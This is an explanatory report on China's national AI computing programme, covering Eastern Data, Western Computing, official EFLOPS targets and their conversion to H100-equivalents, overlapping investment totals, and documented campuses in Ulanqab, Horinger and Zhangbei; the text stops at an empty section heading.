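# China's National AI Computing Programme and the Private US Data-Centre Buildout

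## What is a national AI computing programme, and how did China come to have one?

A national AI computing programme is a government's plan for the data centres, chips, electricity and network lines that a country needs to develop and run artificial intelligence. China's grew out of Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme that the central government launched in February 2022 to steer data centres towards eight hub regions, several of them in the energy-rich west. Ministries have since added targets for AI computing and begun work on a national computing network, which would connect data centres across China and send work to whichever have spare capacity. Private companies also build in the hub regions, so the state is directing an industry that is partly state-owned and partly private. In the United States, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have led and paid for most of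 the comparable construction.

### What happens inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, and it differs from an ordinary data centre largely because of the heat those computers produce. They sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack that does other work, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers release the heat outside the building. Diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails. The chips themselves use less than half of the electricity,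 and cooling uses a significant part of the rest, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

The chips do two kinds of work. One is training, in which a model learns patterns from data through a vast series of small corrections to the numbers that make it up. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would take about 16,000 years to do that many at its full 16-bit speed. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly the number xAI had, would take about two months if they all ran at that speed without pause.

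During training, each chip handles a share of the model or the data. The chips must combine their results at every step before starting the next, so one slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore use chip clusters, in which thousands of chips are wired together closely enough to work on one task. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and that experiments and abandoned models took up much of the rest.

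Inference is the use of a trained model to answer users. One chatbot answer takes on the order of 10^14 operations, which an H100 could in theory do in a tenth of a second. Memory and the links between chips also limit the speed, which is why Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a separate index for inference hardware. One user's request seldom depends on another's, so an operator can spread inference over many sites more easily than a training run. Those sites do not have to be near the user. Epoch AI calculates that a signal covers 2,500 kilometres in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Remote data centres are therefore a reasonable choice for chatbots, but a less obvious one for driverless cars or video games.

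### How to measure one

Electricity is the simplest measure of size. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the city of Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average.

IT power is the maximum electrical power that a data centre's computers can draw, excluding cooling and losses. To estimate the whole site's capacity, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers, such as Microsoft or Alibaba) and by 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power may therefore need 1,200 to 1,400 megawatts from outside, and an announcement of "one gigawatt" can refer to either IT power or the whole site's power. Epoch AI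 estimates that actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

China's official targets count arithmetic instead of electricity. Their unit is the EFLOPS, a billion billion (10^18) operations a second. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a technique for skipping some of the calculations, which doubles the normal rate according to NVIDIA's own account of the chip's design. Without it the H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15, close to a thousand million million. The conversion is then:

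10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1,010

So 1 EFLOPS is roughly the combined rated speed of 1,000 H100s. The machine that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 probably had about 7.5 EFLOPS, from 25,000 chips of an older type.

"16-bit" refers to precision, the length of the numbers the chip works with, and the number of chips needed depends heavily on it. Halving that length roughly doubles the speed. At 8 bits, 1 EFLOPS takes only about 500 H100s, while at 32 bits, on the chip's standard circuits, it takes about 15,000.

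Analysts who compare stocks of different chips often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* does this with 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds instead usually makes little difference, since most chips speed up in the same proportion when they go from 16 to 8 bits. This too compares specifications, and real performance can differ substantially.

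Official Chinese totals do not always state the precision or the age of the chips. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), a report by the state news agency on capacity at the end of June, gives neither. ("Intelligent computing" is the official Chinese term for AI computing.) The total would equal about 2.2 million H100s at 16 bits, or more than 32 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure is hard to believe because the five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips worldwide by late 2025. The total is almost certainly measured at 16 bits, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, labelled the March total as 16-bit. At that precision, the 2030 target reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) would equal nearly ten million H100s.

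Comparing older national totals with recent ones overstates the growth in China's computing capacity. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, and Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, cites 788 EFLOPS six months later. Both figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and data centres. China is unlikely to have built that much in half a year, and the ministry more likely changed how it counts. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian defence institute, treats the earlier national totals as 32-bit figures, which would account for much of the jump.

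The age of the chips also matters, because an EFLOPS of old chips counts the same as an EFLOPS of new ones but uses more power. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020).

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Several of the sites are older than the national plan. China Telecom began a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in 2011, Guizhou province set out to attract data centres in 2013, and Alibaba opened a large one in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, in 2016 (Sinocities, *Mapping China's inland data centers*). In late 2020, four central government bodies led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) proposed a nationwide system of data centres, and an implementation plan followed in May 2021. The NDRC named four hubs in December 2021 and the other four in February 2022 (Smolaks, 2022, *China's Economic Planners Launch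 Four More National Data Center Clusters*). Construction formally began that month.

Within the eight hub regions, the plan marks out ten smaller zones for building. Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* also sets out which regions were to send their data to which others.

| Hub region | Zones for building | Planned part in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Sends data to Inner Mongolia and Gansu |
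| Yangtze River Delta | Shanghai-Suzhou-Jiaxing; Wuhu | Sends data to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Sends data to Guizhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Receives from the Yangtze delta, sends on to Gansu and Guizhou |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Receives from the Beijing region |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Receives from the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing |
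| Gansu | Qingyang | Receives from the Beijing region, the Yangtze delta and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Takes storage and other work that is not urgent |

The programme's name is slightly misleading. Three of the eight hubs surround the big eastern cities, so a data centre in a hub region can be a short drive from Shanghai. Chengdu-Chongqing is inland, but it is one of the largest urban areas in the country.

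The case for the programme in 2022 was mainly about land, energy and regional development rather than large AI models. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) explained that shortages of land and energy were holding back data centres in the east, while the west had space, cool air and renewable power. Officials compared the programme to the canals, pipelines and power lines that already carry water, gas and electricity across the country. They also wanted to bring industry to poorer provinces and cut carbon emissions. Land in Ningxia cost about a twelfth of the Beijing price in 2021, according to figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*. The same article raised the objection that technology companies would rather process data near their customers on the coast.

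The planners divided the work by urgency. Western hubs would take storage, backup and offline analysis, while eastern hubs would keep work that needed a fast response, such as finance, remote medicine and industrial control. Huld also lists AI among the jobs for the eastern hubs. The amounts of electricity involved look small today. Xinhua's example of a "mega data center" used nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 11 megawatts, which is about a hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

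### The turn to AI

The programme's purpose changed after its launch because the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and large language models then sharply increased demand for those chips. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, treats the national computing network as partly a response to the export controls. If China could not buy enough of the best chips, it could pool those it had, mix different types and keep them in use. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, predicted that "in a few years, computing power will be like today's electricity", something a customer pays for without caring where it comes from. His lab was building an early version of such a computing grid with Huawei.

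Official policy caught up in October 2023, when MIIT issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other bodies co-signed, including the central bank and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. The plan set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 percent, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. It also called for 50 intelligent computing centres, up from a target of 30 for 2023. It reversed part of the earlier division of work by including the western hubs, which had begun as a place for backups, among the areas where AI centres should concentrate.

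Much of the plan concerns connections. Delays between data centres in different hubs were to stay within one and a half times the theoretical minimum for the distance, and delays between important sites in the hubs within 5 milliseconds. MIIT and its partners were only to "explore" platforms that could send jobs from one region to another, so the national network was still at the trial stage. The plan also called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where machines filled less than half of the rack space, which indicates that underused data centres were already a concern.

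The plan ran ahead of schedule by its own measure. MIIT counted 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which 90 EFLOPS, or 32 percent, was intelligent computing. The targets were 260 EFLOPS and 30 percent. But the measure is a weak guide to AI capacity, because the plan doesn't specify numerical precision and its glossary defines the total as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. The glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with the computing power of about 500,000 ordinary server processors, which would be of very little use for training a large model.

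### Who decides what

The NDRC, China's chief economic planning body, chose the hub regions and, with three other central departments, approved the zones inside them. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, does much of the coordination between regions and has the job of building the country's data infrastructure.

MIIT sets the targets for capacity, efficiency and network speed, and also tracks the totals. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported MIIT's announcement in September 2026 that it could monitor computing power nationwide. The Data Administration also publishes totals, and put intelligent computing at 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, a rise of 50.9 percent,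 which is consistent with the Data Administration's series. Its total is about a tenth higher than MIIT's for the same date.

These bodies do little of the building themselves. That falls largely to the state-owned telecoms carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which decide how much of their budgets to commit and in which hubs. They also run the long-distance lines, so a data centre in Gansu depends on them even when a private company owns it. Hanso cites Chinese analysts who think state-owned businesses are likely to be the programme's leading stakeholders. Private companies such as Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba decide their own investments within the NDRC's geographic plan.

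Local governments have considerable freedom within the national programme. Provincial leaders head the groups that oversee construction in several hubs, and the 2023 plan encouraged localities to write their own schemes and support key projects with loans and subsidies. Their priorities vary by location. The Beijing government's *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案*, a plan for 2021 to 2023, set out to control the total number of data centres in the capital, close outdated ones and merge small ones, while leaving room for new AI centres. Inland governments, by contrast, want to expand. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, a draft for 2025 to 2027, aims to raise the AI computing under the hub's central dispatch from 30 EFLOPS to 110 in two years.

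Central officials saw the risk in this early on. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning intelligent computing centres, according to MERICS. Liu Liehong, the head of the Data Administration, warned local governments in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* against building blindly.

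## What has China proposed since 2025, and how firm are the figures?

Since January 2025, Chinese ministries have published several investment totals that cover AI data centres, and Bloomberg has reported another, citing unnamed people. The totals range from 2 trillion to more than 7 trillion yuan, count different things and are in some cases inconsistent with each other. The official ones are projections of combined spending by government bodies, state-owned companies and private companies, so a total of 4 trillion yuan does not mean that the central government has set aside that amount.

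Officials were announcing totals of this kind well before the AI boom. *China plans major hike in big data investment* (Ouyang, 2022) reported that in April 2022 the NDRC expected investment in big data centres and related fields to exceed 3 trillion yuan between 2021 and 2025. Less than three years later, another official gave a total of 2 trillion yuan for what sounds like a broader programme. Officials were hardly expecting spending to fall, so they had almost certainly counted different kinds of spending in each total.

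### From data infrastructure to the Six Networks

The official figure of 2 trillion yuan dates from January 2025, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT released their *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025). They aimed to finish the main structure by 2029, according to Xinhua's *China to have national data infrastructure in place by 2029* (2025). "Data infrastructure" is a broad term here, covering the collection, sharing, processing and protection of data, and including a national catalogue with standard identifiers and a way to check who is using it. Construction of the catalogue was not due to start until 2027.

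Shen Zhulin, deputy director of the Data Administration, estimated direct investment in national data infrastructure at 400 billion yuan a year, or about 2 trillion over five years, according to Fan (2025) in *National data infra design underway*. Yicai Global, in *China to Finish Building National Data Infrastructure by 2029*, and Yu (2025), in *New Data Infrastructure Guidelines to Shape Digital Future*, both describe the estimate as preliminary. Shen counted computing facilities as part of the infrastructure, along with networks and security, but it is unclear how much of the money would go to AI data centres.

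Later in 2025, MIIT's action plan for linking computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), called for common standards and labels by 2026 and basic nationwide interconnection of "public" computing by 2028. Public computing is roughly the capacity that operators offer to outside customers, so the 2028 deadline does not obviously apply to machines that a company such as Alibaba keeps for its own use. The plan described the approach as led by the market and promoted by government, with trials before wider use.

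The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's main economic plan for 2026 to 2030, raised the network's political rank. Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that the plan calls for further work on Eastern Data, Western Computing and for computing infrastructure at several levels. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, interprets these passages as a response to US export controls, much as MERICS interpreted the network's origins. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, she explains that the plan would also stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned data centres and encourage businesses to use cloud services. The spending totals and the capacity target came later, from ministries.

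On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for more planning and construction of what officials now call the Six Networks: water, power, computing, communications, underground pipelines and logistics. The motive was largely economic. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presented the programme as a way to raise domestic demand, and Guiyang Daily said that every 100 million yuan of investment creates nearly 600 jobs. A stimulus programme works partly by persuading companies and local governments to invest, so officials have a reason to publish large totals.

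Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, put investment in the Six Networks "and related key areas" at more than 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. This is the largest figure cited and the least useful for judging the AI programme, because it includes canals, gas pipes and power lines. Xinhua listed much smaller sums of central money, which were also not for computing alone: 755 billion yuan from the central investment budget, 1 trillion in ultra-long special treasury bonds and 800 billion in new "policy-based financial instruments".

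### What Bloomberg reported, and Trivium's objection

The most detailed account of a state-funded plan is Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (9 June 2026), which relies on unnamed sources. It reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint to put around 2 trillion yuan into data centres over the next five years. State carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The aim was to connect the scattered sites into one network by 2028.

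Most of the money would come from sovereign debt, including ultra-long special bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. The 2 trillion yuan figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg noted that it was unclear how the state network would work alongside their data centres. Including the power grid could bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

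Bloomberg's sources also cautioned that discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. The NDRC and the finance ministry did not respond to requests for comment. Shares in the Chinese data-centre company GDS still rose on the report by as much as 12 percent before the US market opened, and those of its competitor Vnet by 17 percent.

Trivium China pointed out the next day, in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), that officials had given the same figure, 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they launched the data-infrastructure guidelines 18 months earlier. The dollar amounts differ only because the yuan had strengthened. Yicai Global converted 2 trillion yuan to about $273 billion in January 2025, and Bloomberg converted it to $295 billion in June 2026. Trivium also called the sum "peanuts" because it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest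 US cloud companies were on course to invest $760 billion in 2026.

Trivium is right that the number was not new. The 2028 deadline was not entirely new either, because MIIT had already set that year for connecting public computing. The policy direction on chips was also already public. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reported that in mid-May the vice premier had toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and urged self-reliance in software and hardware.

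Bloomberg's report and Shen's estimate describe different programmes. Shen's estimate covered systems for sharing and securing data as well as computing, and it started in 2025. Bloomberg's covered data centres, started about a year and a half later and left out the big private companies. Neither the 80 percent share for domestic suppliers nor the reliance on sovereign debt appears in accounts of Shen's estimate. Officials may have reused an old number for a new plan, or a source may have attached a familiar number to a plan that did not yet have one. In either case, the January 2025 estimate does not corroborate Bloomberg's 2 trillion figure and instead makes it the weakest part of the report. The description of who would build and operate the network is more informative.

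The financing is plausible in scale, though it would be a heavy new claim on China's ultra-long special bonds. If government debt paid for just over half of 2 trillion yuan, it would have to provide a little more than 200 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the special bonds that the central government planned for all purposes in 2026, and close to the 216.8 billion yuan that the NDRC allocated from those bonds in one batch to 336 projects of many kinds.

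Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the reported plan "should be part of the six-network initiative". Yang told Tomás in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that the plan could give the state carriers a central role in a market that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now dominate. But it would also burden the carriers with heavy investment, and their data centres were already less busy than competitors' sites with Nvidia chips. Yang expected the first demand to come from government-funded sectors such as healthcare and transport.

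### What officials said next

The NDRC has not publicly confirmed or denied Bloomberg's report, but its later statements have a different emphasis. On 18 June, nine days after the report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the government would provide coordination and policy guidance, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily.

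On 31 July, Jiang Yi, another NDRC spokesperson, said computing networks were expected to receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quoted Jiang as saying that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises and would leave "enormous room for private investment". This is the best official figure for the programme, because it covers only computing networks and spans the whole five-year plan. It averages 800 billion yuan a year, twice Shen's annual figure for a wider field.

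"Enterprise" can mean a state-owned company such as China Mobile or a private one such as Tencent. If a state carrier builds a data centre partly with money from government bonds, an official could count the whole project as enterprise investment. The NDRC's and Bloomberg's accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, although "mainly sovereign debt" and "mainly enterprise investment" still describe rather different programmes.

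MIIT published its own five-year plan for the information and communications industry on 7 September. The plan projects a cumulative 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 and sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to Ma's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). It also covers 5G-Advanced and future 6G mobile networks, optical broadband and satellites, so the money is not for computing alone (China Daily, *Connecting nation's computing networks*, 2026). The plan's similar figure of 4.1 trillion yuan is the revenue MIIT expects the industry to earn in 2030, not construction spending.

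One of the plan's tasks, in Ma's English version, is to build information infrastructure "with moderate overcapacity". This is probably a clumsy translation of a stock Chinese phrase for building somewhat ahead of demand. Even on this milder reading, local governments and carriers are supposed to build without waiting for customers, while the Five-Year Plan contains a warning to them against wasteful projects.

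### Which totals overlap

The table lists the sums readers are most likely to see. It includes two that cover only other networks or the power grid, because they are easily mistaken for funding for computing.

| Sum in yuan | What it covers | Period | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion | Data infrastructure, including data sharing, security and computing | Five years from 2025 | Data Administration, preliminary estimate; Fan |
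| About 2 trillion | Data centres, without private companies such as Alibaba | Five years from mid-2026 | Unnamed people, early discussions; Bloomberg |
| At least 5 trillion | The same data centres plus the power grid | Five years from mid-2026 | Unnamed people, early discussions; Bloomberg |
| 4 trillion | New direct investment in computing networks | 2026–2030 | NDRC, official projection; Xinhua |
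| 3.8 trillion | Information infrastructure, including mobile, broadband and computing | To 2030 | MIIT, official plan; Ma |
| More than 5 trillion | The power grid | 2026–2030 | Official projection; Xinhua |
| About 5 trillion | Underground pipelines | 2026–2030 | NDRC, official projection; Xinhua |
| More than 7 trillion | All Six Networks and related areas | 2026 only | NDRC, provisional estimate; Xinhua |

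Bloomberg's 2 trillion could be part of the NDRC's 4 trillion. State-led data centres would then account for about half of the larger sum, and Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies for the rest, but no official has described such a split.

The NDRC's 4 trillion and MIIT's 3.8 trillion are harder to reconcile. Computing is only one part of the information infrastructure in MIIT's plan, yet the NDRC expects more spending on computing alone than MIIT expects in total, so the two bodies must be counting differently. MIIT may be counting mainly what telecoms companies spend, while the NDRC may include spending by cloud companies or on power supply for data centres. Neither explanation has official support. Adding the two figures together would certainly count some projects twice.

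Bloomberg's 5 trillion is also hard to reconcile with the official figures. If 2 trillion of it is for data centres, at least 3 trillion remains for the grid, but the official projection for the grid alone is more than 5 trillion. Bloomberg's sources may have meant only the grid work that serves data centres. The State Grid Corporation, the larger of China's two main grid companies, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). This equals the NDRC's total for computing and is easily confused with it, but it is for power lines and substations.

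The 7 trillion for 2026 is high relative to the five-year totals. The NDRC projects more than 6 trillion for water over the five years, according to People's Daily. With more than 5 trillion for the grid, about 5 trillion for pipelines and 4 trillion for computing, four of the six networks would receive at least 20 trillion, or about 4 trillion a year. If spending were even, communications and logistics would have to account for most of the other 3 trillion in 2026. More likely, the "related key areas" in the estimate are large, or the government is moving spending into the first year to support growth. Computing's average of 800 billion a year would be about 11 percent of the 7 trillion.

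Planned investment can also take a long time to become a working data centre. Trivium China found that in May 2026, operating projects represented only 7.46 percent of planned computing investment in Inner Mongolia, one of the most active hub regions. A low share is normal early in a construction boom, but some of the planned projects will probably never be built.

### What 9,800 EFLOPS means in chips

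MIIT's capacity target is firmer than any of the spending totals, since it has a named ministry behind it, a date and a published starting point of 2,185 EFLOPS. The conversion to H100s again uses 16-bit speeds, the precision that Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives for the official total of mid-2025:

9,800 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 9.9 million H100s

That is about 7.7 million more than the June 2026 total represents, so China would need to add the equivalent of about 1.7 million a year for four and a half years. If the average new chip were half as fast as an H100, China would need twice as many. It would also need to replace any chips it retired, because the target is for the total in place in 2030.

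The target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 looks cautious compared with recent growth. Capacity rose by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, and the target requires only about 40 percent a year from then on. If the recent rate continued, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. The target is more demanding in absolute terms. The official total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to People's Daily, so China added about 300 in the following three months. It would have to add an average of about 420 a quarter until the end of 2030.

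Earlier forecasts are a reason to treat the figures with caution. Tao cites projections from the market research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The Data Administration's count for the end of 2025 was about 50% higher than IDC's figure, and by mid-2026 China was most of the way to the 2028 projection. Construction may have been faster than IDC expected. But MIIT has probably changed how it counts once already, and officials could reach the 2030 target partly by including more machines in the count.

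China's starting capacity is also uncertain when measured in gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate, based on mapping over 1,000 sites, is more than 24 gigawatts. These estimates cover data centres of every kind, so they cannot be used to check a figure in EFLOPS.

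A rough calculation can test whether the money and the target are compatible. The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan would provide about 520,000 yuan ($77,000) for each of the 7.7 million H100 equivalents of new capacity, and Bloomberg's 2 trillion would provide half that. China Mobile is spending 1 billion yuan on a centre in the eastern city of Taizhou that will hold more than 1,000 high-performance servers. If each server has eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the project costs at most 125,000 yuan per chip. At that price, 4 trillion yuan would meet the target with chips a quarter as fast as an H100, and 2 trillion would meet it with chips half as fast.

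One project is weak evidence, and the Taizhou servers may not all be of that type. The calculation also leaves out replacements and long-distance networks. Still, neither sum is far too small for 9,800 EFLOPS, and a shortage of chips could limit the programme before a shortage of money does.

### What "zones" means

English-language accounts of the programme use "zone", "hub" and "cluster" loosely. The official layout is called "8+10+3", which Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) explains as eight national computing hubs, ten national computing clusters and three "computing-electricity coordination zones". The hubs are the hub regions of 2022, and the clusters are the building zones of 2022, not chip clusters.

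The three coordination zones are a newer addition, intended for planning data centres and electricity supply together. The term People's Daily uses for them, 区域, is an ordinary word for an area or region and does not suggest a fenced site or a separate legal regime. Some construction is outside the eight hub regions, for example in Xinjiang, which Xinhua cites as a place that uses wind and solar power for computing.

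Large projects need separate national approval before construction starts, even in a hub region. Hub status brings investment and preferential access to network infrastructure, along with strict targets for clean power and for how fully operators use their facilities, according to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026).

All this is very different from the "Centralized Development Zone" in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025 as a forecast of how advanced AI might arrive. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research. Researchers from the leading companies join a collective under the fictional company DeepCent, and the state creates the zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the Jiangsu coast. The zone has a giant data centre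 with secure offices and housing for the researchers. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

The scenario was roughly right about timing. China's top leaders did raise the priority of AI computing and stress self-reliance in the spring of 2026. The scenario also put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 12 percent, not far from the 15 percent or so that Tao cites from Epoch AI. Its 80 percent figure matches Bloomberg's only by coincidence, because Bloomberg's is the share of technology that would come from Chinese suppliers.

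The forecast has not come true on geography or ownership. China's published plans call for spreading data centres across many provinces and connecting them, whereas the scenario put most new chips in one place. Chinese AI companies still compete with each other and build for themselves. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia alone, with combined investment above 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua. The closest real development came in 2025, when officials told large technology companies to build in specific locations or wait longer for licences, according to Liu in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers*.

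No Chinese ministry appears to have proposed a single national zone for AI development by early December 2026. The NDRC would not announce a secret project, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against such a zone. Investment elsewhere is stronger evidence. If one site were taking four-fifths of China's new chips, the carriers and private companies would have few left for the data centres they are building across the hub regions.

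## What has been built, who owns it, and is it used?

The best-documented AI campuses in China each have roughly 170 to 220 megawatts of IT power in operation, and most of the gigawatt figures in news reports are for planned capacity. State carriers own about a third of the country's data-centre capacity, while other landlords and technology companies own most of the rest. Many AI data centres that local governments promoted stood partly idle in 2024 and 2025, but the large new campuses seem to be filling up.

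### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in the Inner Mongolia hub region about 350 kilometres from Beijing, has overtaken Zhangjiakou as China's largest base for AI computing, according to Caixin Global. It had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with total investment above 500 billion yuan. Some of these projects may not have been built yet, so the count is a poor guide to how many are running. China Money Network (2026), summarising a CNN report from October, put the number at nearly 90 and described them as "slated to be built".

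Electricity use is a better guide. The local statistics bureau reported that internet data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier. Spread over the 4,344 hours of those six months, the average is:

4 × 10^9 kWh ÷ 4,344 h ≈ 920,000 kW

Ulanqab's data centres used about 0.9 gigawatts on average. If data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimates, the city had about 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in operation. That includes cooling and data centres that do no AI work. Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of the city's data centres. It opened its first there in 2020 and ran out of room when demand jumped in late 2023.

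VNET, a Chinese data-centre landlord listed on a US stock exchange, owns the campus with the best measurements. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that its four buildings have 221 megawatts of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Workers began clearing the land in March 2024. The first building opened in July 2025 and the fourth in December. Epoch AI projects 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. It thinks the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. It names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the chips' owner and user, but marks both roles as "speculative".

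Two other projects in the city have much larger planned capacities. Envision, a green-energy company, opened its Galaxy Campus on 6 August 2026, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Envision calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility, but the 2 gigawatts it cites are the planned total. Envision also says the campus has room for a million GPUs (the most common type of AI accelerator). That figure must also refer to the finished campus, since a million chips at 2,000 watts each would use all 2 gigawatts. Customers have booked all of the first phase, and more phases are under construction.

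The other project is DeepSeek's. The company advertised for a senior data-centre engineer in Ulanqab, and Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company wants to add 1 gigawatt there. Caixin Global lists DeepSeek among the companies with computing infrastructure in the city, so it may already have a smaller site there.

Construction in Ulanqab is fast, though probably slower than the builders' best figures suggest. Caixin Global reported that a modular data centre there can be ready in 100 days. Epoch AI's satellite images show that each building in VNET's first group took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, and that its second group is on course to take about two.

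### Horinger, Zhangbei and Guizhou

Huawei's largest documented campus is at Horinger, the building zone near Inner Mongolia's capital, Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its three buildings have 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The first was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August, so the site's power roughly quadrupled in 14 months. Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December 2026, and projects 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. One unconfirmed report describes a second phase that would expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings. Huawei owns the chips and probably uses them to serve many customers.

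Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in the Zhangjiakou zone, has almost the same electrical capacity as Horinger but much less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 169 megawatts but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI believes the site uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export rules. A Chinese data centre's megawatts are therefore of limited use for judging its computing capacity unless its chips are known.

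Guizhou ranks fourth among China's provinces for data centres, according to 2025 figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. But it probably has no single AI site as large as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centres across the major hubs and found only two others likely to match Horinger, the VNET campus and Huawei's site in Wuhu (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Guizhou's capacity is more likely spread over many smaller or older data centres.

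### Wuhu and the coast

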